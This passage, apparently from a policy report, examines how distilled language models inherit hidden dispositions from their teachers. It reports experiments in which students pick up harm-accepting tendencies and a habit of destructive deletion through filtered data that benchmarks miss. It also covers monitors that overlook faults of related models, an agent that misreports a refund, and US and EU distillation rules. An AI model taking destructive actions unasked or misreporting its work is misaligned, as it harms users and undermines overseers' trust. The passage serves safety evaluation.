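| Student | Before distillation | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
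| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

The students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm 15 to 28 percentage points more often than those of the harm-accepting teacher. Two more training runs for Qwen and Granite gave gaps of 17 to 23 points. All the students also improved or did no worse on questions like those they had trained on.

The harm-accepting teacher's effect is clear only when its students are compared with students of other teachers, rather than with their own earlier checkpoints. Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often after learning from this teacher than before. Qwen did so less often, but the decline was not statistically significant. An investigator who had only the earlier checkpoints might have concluded that the teacher was harmless.

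Common tests of the teachers would not have shown the difference either. The three teachers complied with 4.5% to 5.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and scored almost the same on a knowledge benchmark. Their HarmBench results didn't predict the students' results. Granite students complied with 5.5% to 9.0% of the requests, Qwen students with about 21%, and Ministral students with 30% to 39%. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on a student's refusals.

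The students learned part of the disposition from small choices of wording. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, mostly ordinary words and formatting. Excluding these positions from training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions didn't reduce it much, if at all. The gap also remained when another model paraphrased all the answers. Later training to prefer safe replies made the students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified one.

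The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and Granite's students avoided harm about equally often whichever teacher they had (30.3% and 30.7%). Tang and Yen created the dispositions deliberately, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much an ordinary frontier model passes on.

### A deletion habit in filtered traces

For agents, the most relevant experiment concerns destructive actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right solution. This teacher model then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results in a log. They removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

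The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either destroy something or take a milder step such as archiving it. Its first choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama. Some of the increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because it had learned to act at once without investigating first. The best control, a student whose teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, reached 6.9%.

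In a second test, the tools really ran, and the agents could investigate before acting:

| Agent | First action was destructive | Run ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible tools | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

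The controls stayed near the original model on the first measure, while the deleting teacher's student did not, which is good evidence that the habit came from the teacher. A language model checked all 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of destruction and found it in only one, and removing that plan didn't weaken the effect.

The results varied a lot between training runs. Three runs of the same procedure produced destructive first choices in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. With a Qwen student, the average rose from 16.2% before training to 25.5% after, but one of the three runs fell to 3.6%. Transfer between different base models is therefore possible here but much less certain.

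The Llama student's general abilities barely changed. It scored 73.2% on school mathematics, compared with 70.4% for the original, and 65.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.4%. It also usually obeyed explicit prohibitions on deletion, so a test that used only clear rules would have missed most of the problem.

### Why overall similarity can't replace safety tests

Harmful choices make up a small part of most comparisons. Suppose an investigator compares an imitator with its source model on 1,000 decisions, and the agent could destroy something in 20 of them. If the two agree on 95% of all decisions, including 19 of these 20, the similarity score is 95.0%. If the imitator instead deletes something in 7 of the 20 where the source would not, the score is 94.4%. In the customer-service study, gaps several times larger than this 0.6-point difference meant little.

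Overseers therefore need to test each kind of safety behavior directly:

- For refusals, they can send harmful requests along with harmless ones that look similar, since a student may refuse too little or too much.
- For harmful actions, they can run the agent on ambiguous tasks with working tools in a closed environment, and count what it destroys or exposes.
- For honesty, they can ask questions with known answers, and compare what the agent tells the user with the tool results in its trace. An airline agent that reports a refund it never issued would fail.

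Such tests need many runs because serious failures can be rare. An agent that deletes nothing in 300 independent runs might still delete something in about 1% of runs.

### What overseers could use similarity for

A government institute can't test every new open model in depth, so similarity might still help it decide which ones to test first. If a frontier model has shown a dangerous ability, the institute could start with the open models that behave most like it. Ordinary benchmark scores are probably a better first filter, though, because similarity doesn't measure ability. The institute could move a model up the list for a high similarity score, but it shouldn't skip testing a model just because its score is low.

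Researchers could also use similarity to find models that might share a fault. If they discover that one agent deletes files without asking, they could next check models with the same teacher or the same base weights. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that shared weights are the better guide to hidden traits, so weight fingerprints may be more useful here than behavior. But even closely related models can differ on a given fault, as Dang and colleagues' three training runs did, so each model needs its own test.

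The third use concerns monitors, which are models that read an agent's trace and flag harmful steps. A monitor that learned from the same teacher as the agent may overlook the same things, and Goel and colleagues found that models tend to judge similar models too generously. A similarity score could warn an overseer against such a pairing. But the similar monitor can still be the better choice if, for example, it misses 10% of the agent's harmful actions and an unrelated one misses 30%. An overseer can measure these rates by planting known harmful actions in the agent's traces and counting how many each monitor misses. Similarity scores are mainly useful for choosing which monitors to compare and for warning that a monitor may miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

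### What existing rules depend on

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

Distillation would rarely reach this level. The computing power needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the modification would need about 5 trillion. The largest collection that Anthropic has alleged, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would come to about 0.75 trillion tokens if each exchange averaged 5,000. The "original model" is the one whose weights the developer started from, so a developer who trains a Llama model on Claude's replies has modified Llama, however closely the result matches Claude's behavior.

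The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published the brief *Adversarial Distillation* on February 23, 2026. The brief distinguishes authorized distillation from the adversarial kind, which often involves covert access and a breach of the provider's terms. The Forum warns that imitators may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that models distilled for coding may have learned "little, if any, of the safety training" of their sources. The experiments support the concern about safeguards, but they also show that students can inherit dispositions, good or bad. The brief is meant to raise awareness and does not define a measure of likeness or safety.

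The main U.S. proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which two House members introduced on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess cases of "model extraction" and publish a list of the entities responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

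The bill defines extraction largely by breaches of terms of service, which the Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers too broad a definition. It covers how a developer obtained text, not how the developer's model behaves.

A White House memorandum of April 23 (NSTM-4) treats foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends defenses. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

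None of these measures, as published or reported, uses a test of how closely an imitator behaves like its source. Leaving such a test out of sanctions is reasonable, because a false positive could wrongly penalize a developer and nobody knows how common false positives are. A rule meant to protect the public has less need to establish a model's origin. It could require direct safety tests of any sufficiently capable open model, because a harmful tendency is equally dangerous in a model built independently.

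### What a usable report would state

An overseer can act on a comparison between an imitator and its source only if the report gives enough detail to interpret and repeat it:

- The exact model versions, their reasoning settings, and whether the researchers ran downloaded weights or used the developer's service, which might forward requests to another model.
- The scaffold, including the tools, the instructions, the prompt template and the sampling settings.
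- The tasks, how many of them allow a harmful action, and whether the tools really ran. The student of Dang and colleagues' random-task teacher looked dangerous when it had to commit to a plan at once, but not when it could investigate first.
- The control models and the earlier checkpoint. Researchers who train their own students should include one with an ordinary teacher, since the earlier checkpoint alone would have hidden the harm-accepting teacher's effect.
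- The number of repeated runs and the spread between them, including separate training runs if the researchers trained the student. An average of 35.5% means something different when single runs range from 8.8% to 59.8%.
- The error rates, which cover how often the similarity test flags unrelated models, how often it misses real students, and how often any judge model mislabels a reply or an action.

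The report should also give the safety results separately from the similarity score. In an invented example, a report on an airline agent might state that in 20 of the 150 tasks the agent could cancel a booking without the customer's consent, and that the researchers ran each of these tasks ten times. The source model cancelled without asking in 2 of the 200 runs, the imitator in 31, the imitator's earlier checkpoint in 8, and the control models in 5 to 9. An overseer could act on results like these without knowing whether the imitator had learned from the source.
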